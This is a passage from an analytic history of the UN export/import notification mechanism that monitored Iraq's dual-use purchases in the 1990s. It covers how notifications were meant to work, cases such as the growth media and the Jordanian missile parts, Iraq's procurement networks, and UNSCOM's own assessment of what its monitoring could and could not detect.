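Iraq keeps a full file on the purchase, including the contract, shipping documents and letter of credit, at the point of entry and another at the National Monitoring Directorate. Copies of the relevant papers travel with the machine, so an inspector who stopped the lorry on the way to Mosul could check whether it was carrying the machine on the forms and where it was supposed to go. The factory must have the technical documentation ready for inspection.

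At the factory, inspectors examine the machine, tag it and enter it in the site protocol. If Iraq later sells the machine abroad, it must also report the sale, even if the machine has been modified. The inspectors can then close the entry instead of searching for a machine that has left the country.

The drafters listed five uses for the information on the forms. Two were tagging equipment as it came in and confirming where it went, as described above. A third was finding new facilities. If UNSCOM had never heard of the factory near Mosul, it would learn from Iraq's form that the site needed a baseline inspection. A fourth was adding up many forms to see whether Iraq was buying more flow-forming machines than its civilian industry could plausibly use. The fifth was learning about exports that governments had refused, since a refused order could still point to a banned programme. Staff would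 combine all this with inspection results and Iraq's half-yearly declarations to choose sites to inspect.

### When a form is missing or the two disagree

The drafters did not say what each kind of discrepancy would mean, but much of it follows from who had to report what. The table shows this for the invented machine.

| What the joint unit has | What may have happened | What inspectors could do |
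|---|---|---|
| Two forms that agree | An ordinary purchase, or a cover story that the buyer and seller share | Check the machine at the factory and watch how the factory uses it |
| Only Iraq's form | The toolmaker did not tell its government, the government refused the sale, or the deal fell through | Ask the government, and check the border around the expected date |
| Only the supplier government's form | Iraq failed to file, or is hiding the purchase | Visit the named user and the point of entry |
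| Two forms with different users or quantities | A late change, a mistake, or a planned diversion | Compare both forms with the contract and shipping papers in Iraq's files |
| Neither form | No purchase, or one that the buyer and seller both concealed | Search for the machine, or follow up a tip |

If only the supplier's government sent a form, that would be the clearest warning, because Iraq was supposed to start the process. The form would probably also lack a designator number, since the joint unit assigned numbers based on Iraq's first notice.

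The two records were not fully independent, because a government usually learns of a sale from its exporter, and under these rules the exporter learned about the reporting duty from its Iraqi customer. If both kept quiet, neither form would arrive and the joint unit would have nothing to compare. A national licensing law makes a sale harder to hide, because the exporter then needs its own government's permission to ship. The drafters mentioned national licences as one way for a government to meet its obligations but left the choice to each government.

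Even two matching forms prove only that both sides gave the same account of the sale. Someone had to visit the factory to find out whether it was making gas cylinders.

### Why reports and not licences

The drafters rejected an international licensing system, in which a UN body would have had to approve each sale, because they wanted a quick procedure that would delay Iraq's legitimate trade as little as possible. The toolmaker's government therefore did not need the joint unit's permission to allow the machine's export. Governments could still impose stricter controls of their own, including bans.

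The drafters could accept a light procedure at the point of sale because inspectors had strong powers inside Iraq. They pointed out that no other export control system included a right to inspect on the ground in the importing country. An ordinary licensing official has to judge a buyer's intentions before the sale and may never learn whether that judgement was correct, whereas UNSCOM could let a machine through and then inspect it repeatedly.

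That argument depends entirely on access. Without inspectors in Iraq, the joint unit could still have compared forms, but it could not have confirmed that a machine had reached its declared user, and it had no power to stop the next shipment. UNSCOM had recognised this before the Council approved the mechanism. In United Nations (1994), it listed inspections, inventories, sensors and import notifications among the elements of its monitoring, and said that none would be enough alone.

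Pearson (1998), in *Article III*, considered the Iraqi system as one possible model for strengthening the treaty that bans biological weapons. He compared it with prior informed consent, a procedure for trade in hazardous chemicals that 152 countries were taking part in by February 1998. An importing government decides whether it will accept a chemical that other countries have banned or severely restricted, and exporting governments pass the decision on to their companies. The procedure is meant to protect the importing country, so that country's government gets the information and makes the choice. In Iraq's case, the importing government was under suspicion, so the exporters' information had to go to someone else.

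The drafters also decided against inspecting every import. They thought the system could be credible without this if Iraq and its suppliers believed they might be caught. Ekéus wrote that inspectors would visit the declared users and any other place where they had reason to expect listed goods. If experience showed this helped, UNSCOM might also station people at border crossings and customs posts. How far UNSCOM went would depend partly on Iraq's cooperation and partly on what the inspectors learned about Iraqi customs.

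### Wider duties for Iraq than for its suppliers

Iraq had to report everything the annexes covered, including goods described only in general terms. Supplier governments had to report only the items the annexes identified specifically. The drafters worried about overloading governments and collecting more data than anyone could handle. They hoped a simpler duty would encourage governments and companies to report everything of real interest.

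For goods in the general categories, however, the joint unit might receive a form only from Iraq. A missing supplier's form would then not be a warning, and inspectors would be relying on Iraq, which they were supposed to be checking. This was probably a reasonable compromise for low-risk goods. As the trouble with the chemical annex showed, a strict reading could cover soap and paint, and few governments would have been willing to report every shipment of those.

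Governments still had to work out which goods were on their shorter list. The United Nations handbook included technical definitions with the same status as the annexes. Under one definition, equipment was "usable in" an activity if it was suitable for it, even if nobody had configured it for that purpose. An exporter therefore could not avoid the rules by pointing out that it had designed its machine for gas cylinders. The definition of "technology" included blueprints, manuals and training, though governments had to scrutinise training and other technical help only as far as their national laws allowed.

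### Goods that nobody reported

If inspectors found an imported item in Iraq that should have been reported but had not been, the import counted as a violation of the monitoring plans. The rules also created a "strong presumption" that Iraq had bought the item for a banned purpose. Inspectors could then have it destroyed, removed or rendered harmless, as they could with equipment from the old weapons programmes.

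The presumption gave Iraq a reason to report legitimate machines, since reporting took only some paperwork and Iraq could lose a machine it hid. An honest buyer had little reason not to report, so a missing report became evidence that the purchase was not legitimate. The presumption also partly avoided the question al-Anbari had raised in 1991 of how anyone could determine the future purpose of a dual-use item. For an unreported import, inspectors only had to show that the item was on the list, that it had arrived after reporting began and that the required report was missing.

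Iraq risked losing useful equipment over a clerical error, since its officials had great difficulty with UNSCOM's forms in 1994. A strong presumption probably left Iraq some room to show that it had made an honest mistake, but the drafters did not explain how. They also did not say what would happen if Iraq had reported a machine but the supplier's government had not.

### Who could see the forms

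A competitor could learn from a notification who was selling what to whom. Under the rules and Resolution 1051, only UNSCOM and the IAEA could see the information, unless their duties to the Council required otherwise. The two organisations exchanged information freely with each other. The drafters also wanted them to have their own experts to judge what an item could be used for, so that nobody could accuse them of favouring one country's exporters.

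Companies may still have had some reason to worry, because many of UNSCOM's experts were on short loan from governments, and some of those governments' countries had companies that might compete for Iraqi orders. The joint unit needed secure offices as well as rules. By April 1997, according to that month's half-yearly United Nations report, UNSCOM and the IAEA had the infrastructure to keep commercial information confidential.

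Confidentiality also made detection harder. Without access to Iraq's form, a supplier's government could not notice that Iraq had misdescribed the toolmaker's product or named a different factory. Only the joint unit could check for this, so its staff needed to understand the goods well enough to recognise a suspicious difference.

### Goods that change destination on the way

The toolmaker might sell the machine to a trading company in a third country, and the company might then send it to Iraq. The toolmaker's government would see an ordinary export to the third country and have no reason to file a form. Customs officers in the third country might not record an import, because goods only passing through usually count as transit. Iraq had used this kind of route before. UNMOVIC later established that more than 200 foreign suppliers had provided major items for Iraq's chemical, biological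 and missile programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990, and that dozens of trans-shipment companies had helped deliver them.

The drafters tried to close this gap by giving the country of transit a duty to report. If its government received information that Iraq had become the goods' final destination after they left the country of origin, it had to notify the joint unit. A similar rule applied to bonded warehouses, where goods can be stored without entering the country for customs purposes. A government had to report if it learned that the owner of listed goods in such a warehouse had redirected them to Iraq.

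The drafters also defined "supplier" broadly, as anyone involved in a transaction who became aware that a listed item was going to Iraq. The definition covered the trading company as well as the toolmaker.

All these duties began only when someone found out about the shipment, so a government that did not examine transit cargo or ask questions about it could easily have nothing to report. Resolution 1051 did require governments to pass on any information they had, which might include intelligence, about attempts to evade the mechanism. Inside Iraq, inspectors could search any point of entry without notice and make Iraq hold a consignment unopened until they arrived. If the transit country missed the machine, those searches were the main remaining chance of catching it.

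### Consent, excessive purchases and disputes

The drafters described the mechanism as a reporting system, but they kept a few controls that worked more like licences. Iraq could not acquire certain chemical and biological items without UNSCOM's prior consent. It had to send the consent to the supplier, whose government attached it to the notification. If a company told its government that Iraq was trying to buy a prohibited item without that consent, the government had to inform the joint unit. The exception was emergency vaccines, which Iraq could import while notifying UNSCOM, and UNSCOM would then confirm its consent to the supplier. The IAEA's nuclear plan required the IAEA or the Sanctions Committee to approve transfers to Iraq, but the new mechanism would replace that requirement once sanctions ended.

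The most contentious rule dealt with purchases that were individually lawful but excessive in total. Suppose the forms showed that Iraq had ordered twenty flow-forming machines when its cylinder factories could use three. UNSCOM or the IAEA would first notify Iraq and call on it to stop arranging further purchases. The joint unit would then send all states a circular recommending that they make no new commitments to supply the machines until further notice. If existing contracts were also a problem, UNSCOM or the IAEA would hold confidential talks with the suppliers' governments. The same procedure applied if the machines were of higher quality than Iraq's permitted work could justify.

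Such a circular would only have been a recommendation, but a government that ignored it would have been knowingly adding to a purchase that UN inspectors considered suspicious. In practice, it could have worked much like a temporary embargo on one type of product. Russia worried that this rule would treat suppliers unequally. In the UN Security Council debate of March 1996, its delegate proposed that when UNSCOM objected to a delivery as excessive, it should give that supplier's government information on other countries' deliveries of the same class of goods.

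The proposal would have let a government check whether UNSCOM was being fair. It would also have revealed other countries' trade, at least in total, and Russia had asked in the same speech for guarantees on trade secrets. Figures without company names might have satisfied both demands, but they would still have revealed who was selling a machine if only one or two countries made it.

A supplier's government might also disagree with the inspectors about whether the toolmaker's machine was on the list, or whether Iraq could have it. The two sides first had to try to settle the matter in confidence. If they failed, either could take it to the Security Council or the Sanctions Committee. Some of Iraq's potential suppliers were permanent members of the Council who could veto its decisions, so an appeal there might not have helped UNSCOM.

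### Buying under the embargo

In the invented sale the embargo has ended, but in reality it was still in force. The Sanctions Committee still had to approve each sale, and for a listed item it first had to seek advice from UNSCOM or the IAEA. If it approved the sale, it told them so that they could arrange to monitor the item in Iraq. The gas-cylinder factory would have had to persuade the Committee that its machine was essential for civilian needs, and might well have failed.

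From 1996 Iraq and the supplier's government had to send their notifications as well. Most listed goods that entered lawfully in these years should also have had a third record, the Committee's own decision. The early operation was therefore useful practice for the paperwork but a fairly easy test of detection, because the UN had generally examined the sale before the goods were shipped. The UN never faced the harder task of finding undeclared purchases among a large volume of free trade.

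### The mechanism in operation, 1996 to 1998

UNSCOM had begun studying how goods entered Iraq before the Council approved the mechanism. A first team inspected Iraqi import facilities in 1995, and two more followed in May and November 1996. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996), UNSCOM and the IAEA also sent experts to explain the requirements to Iraqi officials, and set up a resident export/import group at the Baghdad centre. Iraq's early notifications mainly concerned chemical-related materials.

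On 7 May 1996, four days before the Council's deadline, UNSCOM sent every government the two-volume handbook with the forms and instructions. In July, Ekéus gave Council members and Iraq's former major suppliers until 15 September to object in writing to the 1 October start. Only one government objected, but this was weak evidence that the rest were prepared, because a government that had not opened the handbook would also have stayed silent.

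A member state gave the joint unit a computerised database, but UN headquarters gave UNSCOM no more office space, even though the number of UNSCOM staff there had trebled since 1991. UNSCOM reported that the lack of space severely limited how many experts it could add to the unit.

The volume of trade was small. By October 1997, a year after supplier governments began reporting, the joint unit had been notified of about 75 transactions, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1997). In the previous six months, the Baghdad group had made about 130 inspections, some of them at points of entry. The United Nations' *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998) recorded about 50 more transactions in the six months to April 1998, most of them for goods bought under the oil-for-food programme.

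That makes about 125 transactions in eighteen months, or roughly seven a month. The half-yearly reports do not show how many governments filed notifications, and their totals do not separate transactions that both sides reported from those that only one did. The totals therefore do not show how often the two records matched, which would have been the most direct measure of whether the pairing worked.

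In April 1998 UNSCOM reported that supplier governments had generally cooperated well with the procedure, but that some still did not understand the reporting requirements or which goods they applied to. Russia had warned of this kind of trouble in 1996, when it asked for clearer rules on the timing, form and content of notifications and for a briefing for national experts in New York. UNSCOM had also begun to review the annexes to make sure they concentrated on the goods that mattered.

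More importantly, UNSCOM said it would need significantly more resources to carry out the existing procedures in full, even at seven transactions a month, and that this had serious implications for when sanctions were eased. Much of the effort per shipment went into physical work such as visiting sites and tagging equipment, which a faster database would not have reduced. The drafters had tried to keep the system simple, but they had designed it for more trade than UNSCOM could have followed with the staff it had then.

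The Baghdad group continued to verify arrivals until UNSCOM withdrew on 16 December 1998. The United Nations' *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1999) records about 70 export/import inspections between early October and the withdrawal, although Iraq had stopped all of UNSCOM's work for more than two weeks in November. Iraq filed no more notifications after 15 December.

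## Comparing the records to find undeclared goods

UNSCOM had been comparing records for several years before the joint unit in New York received its first notification. It asked foreign governments and companies what they had sold to Iraq, compared the answers with Iraq's declarations, and sent inspectors to look for the goods. This work helped expose Iraq's biological weapons programme in 1995, before the Security Council adopted Resolution 1051.

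This kind of comparison has four possible outcomes. In the table, "reported" means the item has a paper record, such as a notification, a supplier's invoice or an Iraqi declaration.

| Outcome | What it implies | Which half of the system reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported and found | The item reached Iraq and is where it should be, though its owner could still misuse it or move it | Both. Inspectors use the record to find the item and then confirm it is there |
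| Reported but missing | Someone has used it up, destroyed it, hidden it or sent it to a different user | The paper record, since inspectors would not otherwise know to look for the item |
| Found but unreported | Someone bought or built it without declaring it, either to hide it or through carelessness | Inspection |
| Neither reported nor found | There was no purchase, or everyone involved has concealed it | Neither. It takes intelligence, a seizure on the way or an informant |

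The last outcome is the hardest to interpret, because the file on a country that bought nothing looks the same as the file on one that smuggled goods successfully.

### The growth media

In 1988 an Iraqi purchasing office called the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth media. The office bought goods for the research centre that ran the biological weapons programme, according to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities*. UNSCOM inspectors found media in Iraq in the original containers, used them to identify the seller, and got the types and quantities from the seller.

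UNSCOM (1995) reported its findings to the Security Council that April. Iraq had declared that all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms of growth media a year. At that rate, the roughly 39 tonnes imported in 1988 would have lasted almost two centuries, though the manufacturer guaranteed them for only four or five years. Inspectors had found about 22 tonnes still in storage and put them under monitoring, but the other 17 tonnes were missing.

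Iraq said that the office had bought the media for hospital laboratories and had ordered too much by mistake, just once. Several details contradicted this:

- Media spoils quickly after opening, so hospitals normally get it in packets of up to a kilogram. This shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms.
- The office had bought only a few types, and not the ones that hospitals used most. They were suitable for growing the bacteria that cause anthrax and botulism.
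- The Ministry of Health had kept placing its own small orders. It bought a few kilograms of two types only months after the purchasing office had imported more than two tonnes of the same two.
- UNSCOM had information about further purchases in 1989 and 1990, and found more large packages in Iraq.

Iraq said that it had sent the missing 17 tonnes of media to provincial hospitals, and that rioters had destroyed them after the Gulf War along with all the paperwork. By this account, none had gone to Baghdad or any other region that escaped the riots. Nobody had restocked the hospitals either, although tonnes of usable media were still in storage. Iraq produced documents to show that a ministry warehouse had received the media, but later admitted that it had "recreated" those documents.

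This evidence showed that the official explanation was false, though it did not prove that Iraq had grown anthrax. UNSCOM concluded that there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of the media for weapons. UNSCOM's *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995) records that over the next two months other governments sent more documents supporting this conclusion, while Iraq refused to discuss the subject. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced biological agents, but it denied putting them into weapons. On 17 August it admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

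The growth media were a large part of the reason for Iraq's July admission, but politics also played a part. Iraq had offered in May to settle the biological question if UNSCOM declared the chemical and missile files closed, and it confessed after deciding that UNSCOM's June report was favourable enough. The August admission came days after Hussein Kamel, the general who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan.

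In July, between the two admissions, Iraq gave new figures in a draft declaration for the agents it had produced and the media it had consumed. UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted both to explain away the missing tonnes, according to the United Nations report of October 1995. In March 1997, a panel of international experts concluded that Iraq had still not reported all its imports, particularly those of growth media.

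Seven years passed between the 1988 imports and Iraq's admission, and inspectors were in the country for the last four. UNSCOM got the quantities from a supplier, evidence about the packaging and surviving drums from inspections, and the hospital figures from Iraq. It needed all three, because a large import would have been weak evidence without a measure of normal use. The formal mechanism did not contribute, since the Council approved it almost nine months after the July admission.

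### What the sellers knew

Suppliers also helped UNSCOM investigate purchases that had left little or nothing for inspectors to find. For example, UNSCOM had evidence that the same purchasing office had bought four filling machines in 1989, which have many uses, including filling munitions with bacteria. When UNSCOM confronted Iraq, it acknowledged the purchase and said that bombing had destroyed the machines at Salman Pak, its declared site for military biological research. But Iraq could show no scrap, and it had earlier declared that it had moved all the equipment out of Salman Pak before the bombing began.

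Some orders never led to a delivery. Iraq denied trying to buy particular strains of anthrax, but the company it had approached confirmed the attempt. Another potential supplier told UNSCOM about an order for a sophisticated air filtration system for laboratories at the Al Hakam factory. Iraq denied this too, and said it had lost that page of the building plans. Inspectors inside Iraq could have discovered a failed order only if someone had kept the correspondence.

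In the chemical field, supplier governments gave UNSCOM a great deal of information in 1993 and 1994. According to the United Nations report of April 1996, this information contradicted Iraq's 1992 declaration and showed large gaps in it, which led Iraq to submit a new declaration in March 1995. With suppliers' help, inspectors identified dozens of undeclared pieces of chemical processing equipment. For missiles, a former supplier provided serial numbers as well as quantities, so inspectors could account for individual missiles rather than rely on a total.

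These records also had gaps. The papers that Iraq released in August 1995 showed at least $100 million of undeclared purchases for its main chemical weapons complex, although Iraq had said that it had declared everything it bought for the complex. Some governments never answered UNSCOM's questions. When UNSCOM issued its closing report, circulated as *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999), it was still waiting for several replies about Iraq's foreign purchases.

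UNSCOM also had to be careful about what it revealed to Iraq. Tucker describes how Iraq tried to work out what the inspectors knew and tailored its declarations to match, so that it increasingly told them things they had already discovered. The inspectors responded by withholding some of what they knew. Iraq knew that some suppliers had talked, but not which ones or how much they had said, so in many cases it named suppliers the inspectors had never heard of.

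### When the totals balance, and when they don't

UNSCOM's usual method was a "material balance". It added up everything Iraq had imported or made, subtracted what Iraq had used or destroyed, and looked for whatever was left. Iraq could defeat this by overstating what it had used or destroyed. In 1992 it declared that it had destroyed 89 long-range missiles the previous summer, when it had destroyed only 83. UNSCOM's analysis and Iraq's admissions showed in 1995 that Iraq had inflated the number to hide undeclared tests and its efforts to build its own missiles. An inspector who only compared imports with declared losses would have had no reason to look for the tests or the home-made engines.

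The ingredients for VX, an extremely lethal nerve agent, present the opposite problem. Iraq said it had imported more than 400 tonnes of two key ingredients in 1987 and 1988, produced only 260 kilograms of VX, and lost or thrown away nearly all the rest. It said it had dumped one ingredient on open ground and in pits in 1991, and that wartime bombing had destroyed the other. Inspectors found traces of both chemicals in the places Iraq had described but could not tell how much had been there.

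Missing goods are therefore weak evidence of hidden goods, especially where the owner has destroyed some in secret. But a declaration can be false even when inspectors confirm part of it. In the spring of 1995, inspectors took samples from pits where Iraq said it had buried one of the VX ingredients. They found the pure chemical, and the pits were roughly the right size. That November, Iraq admitted to making 3.3 tonnes of VX, more than twelve times the amount it had declared earlier in the year. UNSCOM's *Tenth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995) records the new figures, which UNSCOM still could not verify.

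### The missile parts in Jordan

Late in 1995, Jordan intercepted a large shipment of high-grade missile components on its way to Iraq. Iraq at first denied trying to buy them. UNSCOM sent a team in January 1996 and found that some guidance and control components had already reached Iraq in July 1995. Other components and testing equipment were in a free port in Jordan, waiting to be shipped. UNSCOM's experts judged that missiles with ranges of thousands of kilometres used such components, and Iraqi investigators agreed that they were banned.

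The missile monitoring system had been running for nearly a year when the parts arrived in July. Iraq did not declare them, and inspectors did not find them. UNSCOM had told the Council in October that Iraq was again buying from abroad for its missile plants, through middlemen and front companies. The seizure then gave UNSCOM physical evidence and a route to trace. Iraq began to disclose the deal in mid-December, about five months after the delivery.

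The director of a major Iraqi missile plant said that he had destroyed all the delivered parts in August and had told his government about them that month and again in October. Even if that was true, the government waited until December to tell UNSCOM and publicly denied the purchase in the meantime. UNMOVIC later described what appears to be the same deal, without naming the people or countries. It said that a foreign middleman was under contract to several Iraqi missile plants and worked closely with Iraqi intelligence. He found a source in one country, set up an office and several bank accounts, and shipped the parts through a chain of private companies. UNMOVIC also said that Iraq handed over the parts from earlier deliveries after the seizure, which is hard to reconcile with the director's claim that he had destroyed them.

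Iraq also gave UNSCOM 18 gyroscopic instruments for banned missiles in October 1995, two months before it disclosed the deal. Missiles use gyroscopes to track their direction in flight. UNSCOM reported these instruments separately from the Jordanian shipment, as items Iraq had held without a satisfactory explanation. Iraq admitted ordering one of its plants to start work on prohibited gyroscopic instruments in late 1993.

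Like the growth media case, this one predates Resolution 1051, and UNSCOM used it to argue for starting the new mechanism quickly. Notifications would probably not have stopped the deal. The components were banned outright, so neither the plants nor the middleman had any reason to file a notification that could not make the purchase legal. The more relevant part of the mechanism was the duty on governments to report what they knew about attempted evasion.

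### The undeclared equipment of 1996 and 1997

In the six months to April 1997, the first in which supplier governments sent notifications, UNSCOM's teams visited sites with several hundred pieces of undeclared dual-use equipment. According to the United Nations report for that period, inspectors had discovered about 200 key items of chemical equipment, including heat exchangers, glass reactor vessels and distillation columns, and about 800 related pieces. Biological teams found several significant items, along with spare parts and supplies.

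Inspectors made these discoveries by visiting the sites and comparing the equipment they saw with Iraq's half-yearly declarations. UNSCOM did not say that a notification under the new mechanism had led to any of them, although the dates might suggest it. Nor did it report when the equipment had entered Iraq. Much of it may have been there for years, in which case a system for reporting new imports would not have recorded it. UNSCOM had already complained in December 1995 that it kept finding undeclared chemical equipment.

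Some of the unreported equipment was certainly old. According to UNSCOM, Iraq removed 197 pieces of glass production equipment from its main chemical weapons plant before inspectors first arrived in 1991, then moved them repeatedly between sites around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996. In March 1997 the IAEA dug up three places south of Lake Tharthar where Iraq had declared it had buried nuclear equipment. Many of the hundreds of items matched Iraq's declaration, but they included an undeclared store of unused, very expensive corrosion-resistant valves. Instruments that detect buried objects helped the inspectors, but Iraq had already told them where to dig.

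UNSCOM used Iraq's declarations to decide what to monitor, so the number of omissions mattered more than any one item. A single undeclared distillation column did not mean there was a secret weapons plant, because the equipment was dual-use. But if inspectors could find hundreds of unlisted pieces at the sites they visited, there were probably more at sites they had not visited.

### How Iraq had bought its equipment

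UNMOVIC's account of Iraq's purchasing relies on Iraq's own 2002 declaration, so it may leave out whatever Iraq still wanted to hide. It is nevertheless the fullest description of the purchasing that the notification system had to monitor.

In the 1970s and early 1980s, Iraq had little need for secrecy because no international controls covered dual-use chemical and biological goods or missile technology, and it had oil money and good credit. Its agencies signed contracts directly with foreign companies and paid through Iraqi state banks, and the seller normally arranged the shipping. Some suppliers knew what their goods were for, but many did not.

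That changed after UN investigators found in 1984 that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq war. Several governments began to require licences for exports of the chemicals involved, and in 1985 some of them formed the Australia Group to coordinate their controls. The Missile Technology Control Regime followed in 1987. The controls left Iraq's chemical weapons programme short of ingredients and equipment, and prevented its biological programme from buying the large fermenters it wanted.

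Iraq adapted by putting more companies between itself and the manufacturer. A broker with an office in a third country would arrange for a trading company there to buy the goods, with paperwork that did not mention Iraq. Freight companies might send the goods through several ports to one of Iraq's neighbours, where an Iraqi shipping firm collected them. Each stage could need its own bank account, and about 80 branches of foreign banks handled transactions for the weapons programmes. Iraqi officials abroad, most of them linked to the intelligence service, paid in cash when a seller would accept it.

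Buying through such chains was expensive, but Iraq bought more than 1,000 tonnes of chemical weapons ingredients this way. In one case it obtained several hundred tonnes of a key ingredient with a false end-user certificate, the document in which a buyer declares who will use the goods. Iraq also moved its orders to countries with weaker controls, bought more than it needed in case supplies stopped, and tried to buy foreign companies outright to get their technology.

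The long chains left many traces, and UNSCOM learned to use them. Shipping marks on crates often included a code for the Iraqi user. Inspectors went through accounts at Iraqi bank branches, where the codes on contracts and letters of credit showed which organisation had paid. They interviewed everyone from senior managers to the truck drivers who had delivered the goods. However, most of these traces are useful only to someone who already suspects a purchase and can enter the building where the papers are.

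### What a notification would have caught

If the mechanism had existed in 1988, it would probably have been most useful for detecting the growth media imports. The purchasing office dealt openly with foreign companies, so Iraq and the supplier's government might both have filed forms that named hospitals as the users. The forms would have agreed, but anyone who knew how much the hospitals used would have noticed that the quantity was too large. The joint unit could then have asked questions before the drums left the supplier's country. Iraq could have made the excess harder to notice by splitting the order among ministries. It bought some laboratory equipment and materials for the biological programme through the ministries of agriculture, oil and health, so the joint unit would have had to add up purchases across the government.

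False end-user certificates are harder to catch by comparing records. When Iraq bought a fermenter for Al Hakam, it stated that a different organisation would install it at a different site. Both forms would have given the same false address, and only a prompt visit to that address would have exposed the lie.

If Iraq bought through a broker and a third country, there might have been no forms at all, since it arranged these deals so that neither the manufacturer's government nor the transit country would learn where the goods were going. Iraq could also buy something less suspicious than the finished item. Tucker gives the example of the electromagnets, 4.5 metres across, that Iraq used to enrich uranium, which it ordered from a European foundry as rough castings and finished at home. An official could have reported such a casting accurately without knowing what it was for.

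Notifications also could not show what happened to a machine years after it arrived. Iraq took most of its equipment for producing biological agents from civilian facilities that had bought it for legitimate purposes. In November 1988 it moved nine large fermenters from its Veterinary Research Laboratories to Al Hakam. At about that time it signed a contract abroad for a 5,000-litre fermenter, but the supplier's country refused an export licence. Export controls could not stop Iraq from diverting the nine it already had. Detecting such diversion takes tags and return visits. In June and July 1995, for example, UNSCOM's chemical team noticed that Iraq had moved and used four major tagged items at two sites without permission, and made Iraq put them back.

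The clearest known failures of the mechanism itself came between 1996 and 1998. UNMOVIC reports that inspectors found several cases in which Iraqi facilities had obtained listed foreign goods outside the mechanism. Iraq said the facilities had bought them on the "local market" from private Iraqi trading companies. Iraq had given UNSCOM much the same explanation for missile equipment in 1995, and UNSCOM had concluded that in most cases Iraq had actually imported it. This time the explanation was probably partly true, since UNMOVIC saw the purchases as the start of a shift from state buyers to networks of private businessmen.

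The rules still required Iraq to report such imports, whoever brought them in. But a private trader might not have known that a pump or valve was on a UN list, and may have faced little risk of punishment in Iraq. The monitoring plans required Iraq to make it a crime for its companies and citizens to take part in banned weapons work, but by April 1997 it still had not passed the necessary laws. Inspectors discovered the purchases at the factories, after the sales were complete.

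## How well the system worked, with and without inspectors

UNSCOM knew about many of these gaps. During 1998 it reviewed four years of missile monitoring and reported the results in the closing report attached to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999). It listed what it could and could not detect with high confidence, so readers can check its judgements against what later inspectors and investigators found in Iraq.

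### What UNSCOM thought it could detect

UNSCOM was confident about anything Iraq had declared. It could follow declared design work, tests and production, and monitor what Iraq made on any machine inspectors had identified. It also knew Iraq's declared projects well enough to notice a sudden jump in skill, which would suggest Iraqi engineers were practising somewhere else.

UNSCOM was much less confident about small projects. Even at a listed factory, a team designing a banned missile or building a few prototype parts could clear away the evidence before inspectors arrived. Large-scale production would take longer to hide, and UNSCOM gave itself a "fair chance" of finding it over time. To catch a project early, it would have had to regularly search files and computers in the offices where Iraq designed and managed its missiles. It also could not trace Iraq's spending without inspecting banks,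 or rely on discovering missile work that Iraq did abroad.

Another weakness was that UNSCOM did not expect to reliably find a banned component if Iraq imported it without a notification and then stored it, or used it at an unlisted site.

The missile monitoring was mainly meant to stop Iraq from fielding a significant force of banned missiles. UNSCOM thought it would detect such a force if Iraq built it at home, because Iraq would have to make missiles in large numbers. If Iraq bought the missiles, UNSCOM would depend largely on a tip from the supplier's government. It doubted that its monitoring would find missiles hidden since the Gulf War, because the monitoring teams had never looked for them. UNSCOM claimed even less for its monitoring of biological weapons, which it called "at best a deterrent" at the sites it inspected.

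Iraq's work on ammonium perchlorate, an ingredient of solid rocket fuel, fell between the easy and the hard cases. Iraq began developing a plant in 1995 without telling UNSCOM. Early in 1996 inspectors found a pilot plant at a site not on their list, and in late 1997 Iraq told UNSCOM it was building a full-scale one. The inspectors found the project late but well before full production, and only because they looked beyond the listed sites.

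### The assumption of cooperation

UNSCOM had chosen the least intrusive monitoring it thought would work, and that choice made sense only if Iraq cooperated. UNSCOM assumed that Iraq would declare its missile work fully, open its sites and answer questions. It also assumed that the government had decided to obey the Council and would make its officials obey too, so that inspectors could treat a discrepancy as an honest mistake. It expected a complete account of the old weapons programmes, which would let the monitoring teams concentrate on Iraq's permitted work while separate teams searched for leftover weapons.

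These assumptions were reasonable in 1994, when Iraq had just accepted Resolution 715 and badly wanted the Council to lift sanctions. In June 1995 UNSCOM told the Council that it had done most of what was required on chemical weapons and missiles, and that its monitoring could detect any attempt to rebuild either. Iraq had been pressing for such a finding, and it also wanted UNSCOM to declare the monitoring operational and the IAEA to close the nuclear file, according to the United Nations (1995). In July Saddam Hussein threatened to stop cooperating unless the Council moved towards lifting sanctions, and his foreign minister set a deadline of 31 August.

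### What Iraq disclosed in August 1995

On 7 August General Hussein Kamal left Baghdad for Jordan. Within a week the Iraqi government dropped its deadline and invited Ekéus back. It said Kamal had hidden information from UNSCOM and ordered technical staff to keep it even from senior ministers.

Iraq then disclosed far more than its biological weapons. It acknowledged making engines for Scud-type missiles, some from imported parts and some from its own. By the end of September it had also described designs for missiles with ranges of up to 3,000 kilometres and one meant to carry a nuclear device. According to the United Nations report of October 1995, UNSCOM also learned that chemical weapons work had taken place outside Iraq's main complex, which Iraq had always denied. UNSCOM therefore had to re-examine some of its site protocols and expected to add sites.

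On 20 August, just after Ekéus had complained in public that Iraq had not given him a single document, an Iraqi general asked him to stop at Kamal's farm on his way to the airfield. In a locked chicken house there, his team found boxes with more than half a million pages, most of them about the nuclear programme. The boxes held no records from the defence ministry or from the headquarters that had managed the weapons programmes. Aerial photographs later showed that someone had removed several shipping containers from the farm shortly before the visit. The farm's manager said that officers of the Special Security Organization, an Iraqi security service, had taken over the farm about ten days before the visit.

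UNSCOM did not accept that Kamal alone was responsible for hiding the papers. Its *Chronology of Main Events* says only that he "ostensibly" hid them. In March 1998 inspectors found Iraqi documents from 1993 about removing and safeguarding missile records, which UNSCOM took as evidence of an organised effort.

Ekéus met Kamal in Amman on 22 August for about three hours, according to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995). Kamal told him that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. UNSCOM could not take his word for it, because Iraq had destroyed them in secret and said it had kept no records.

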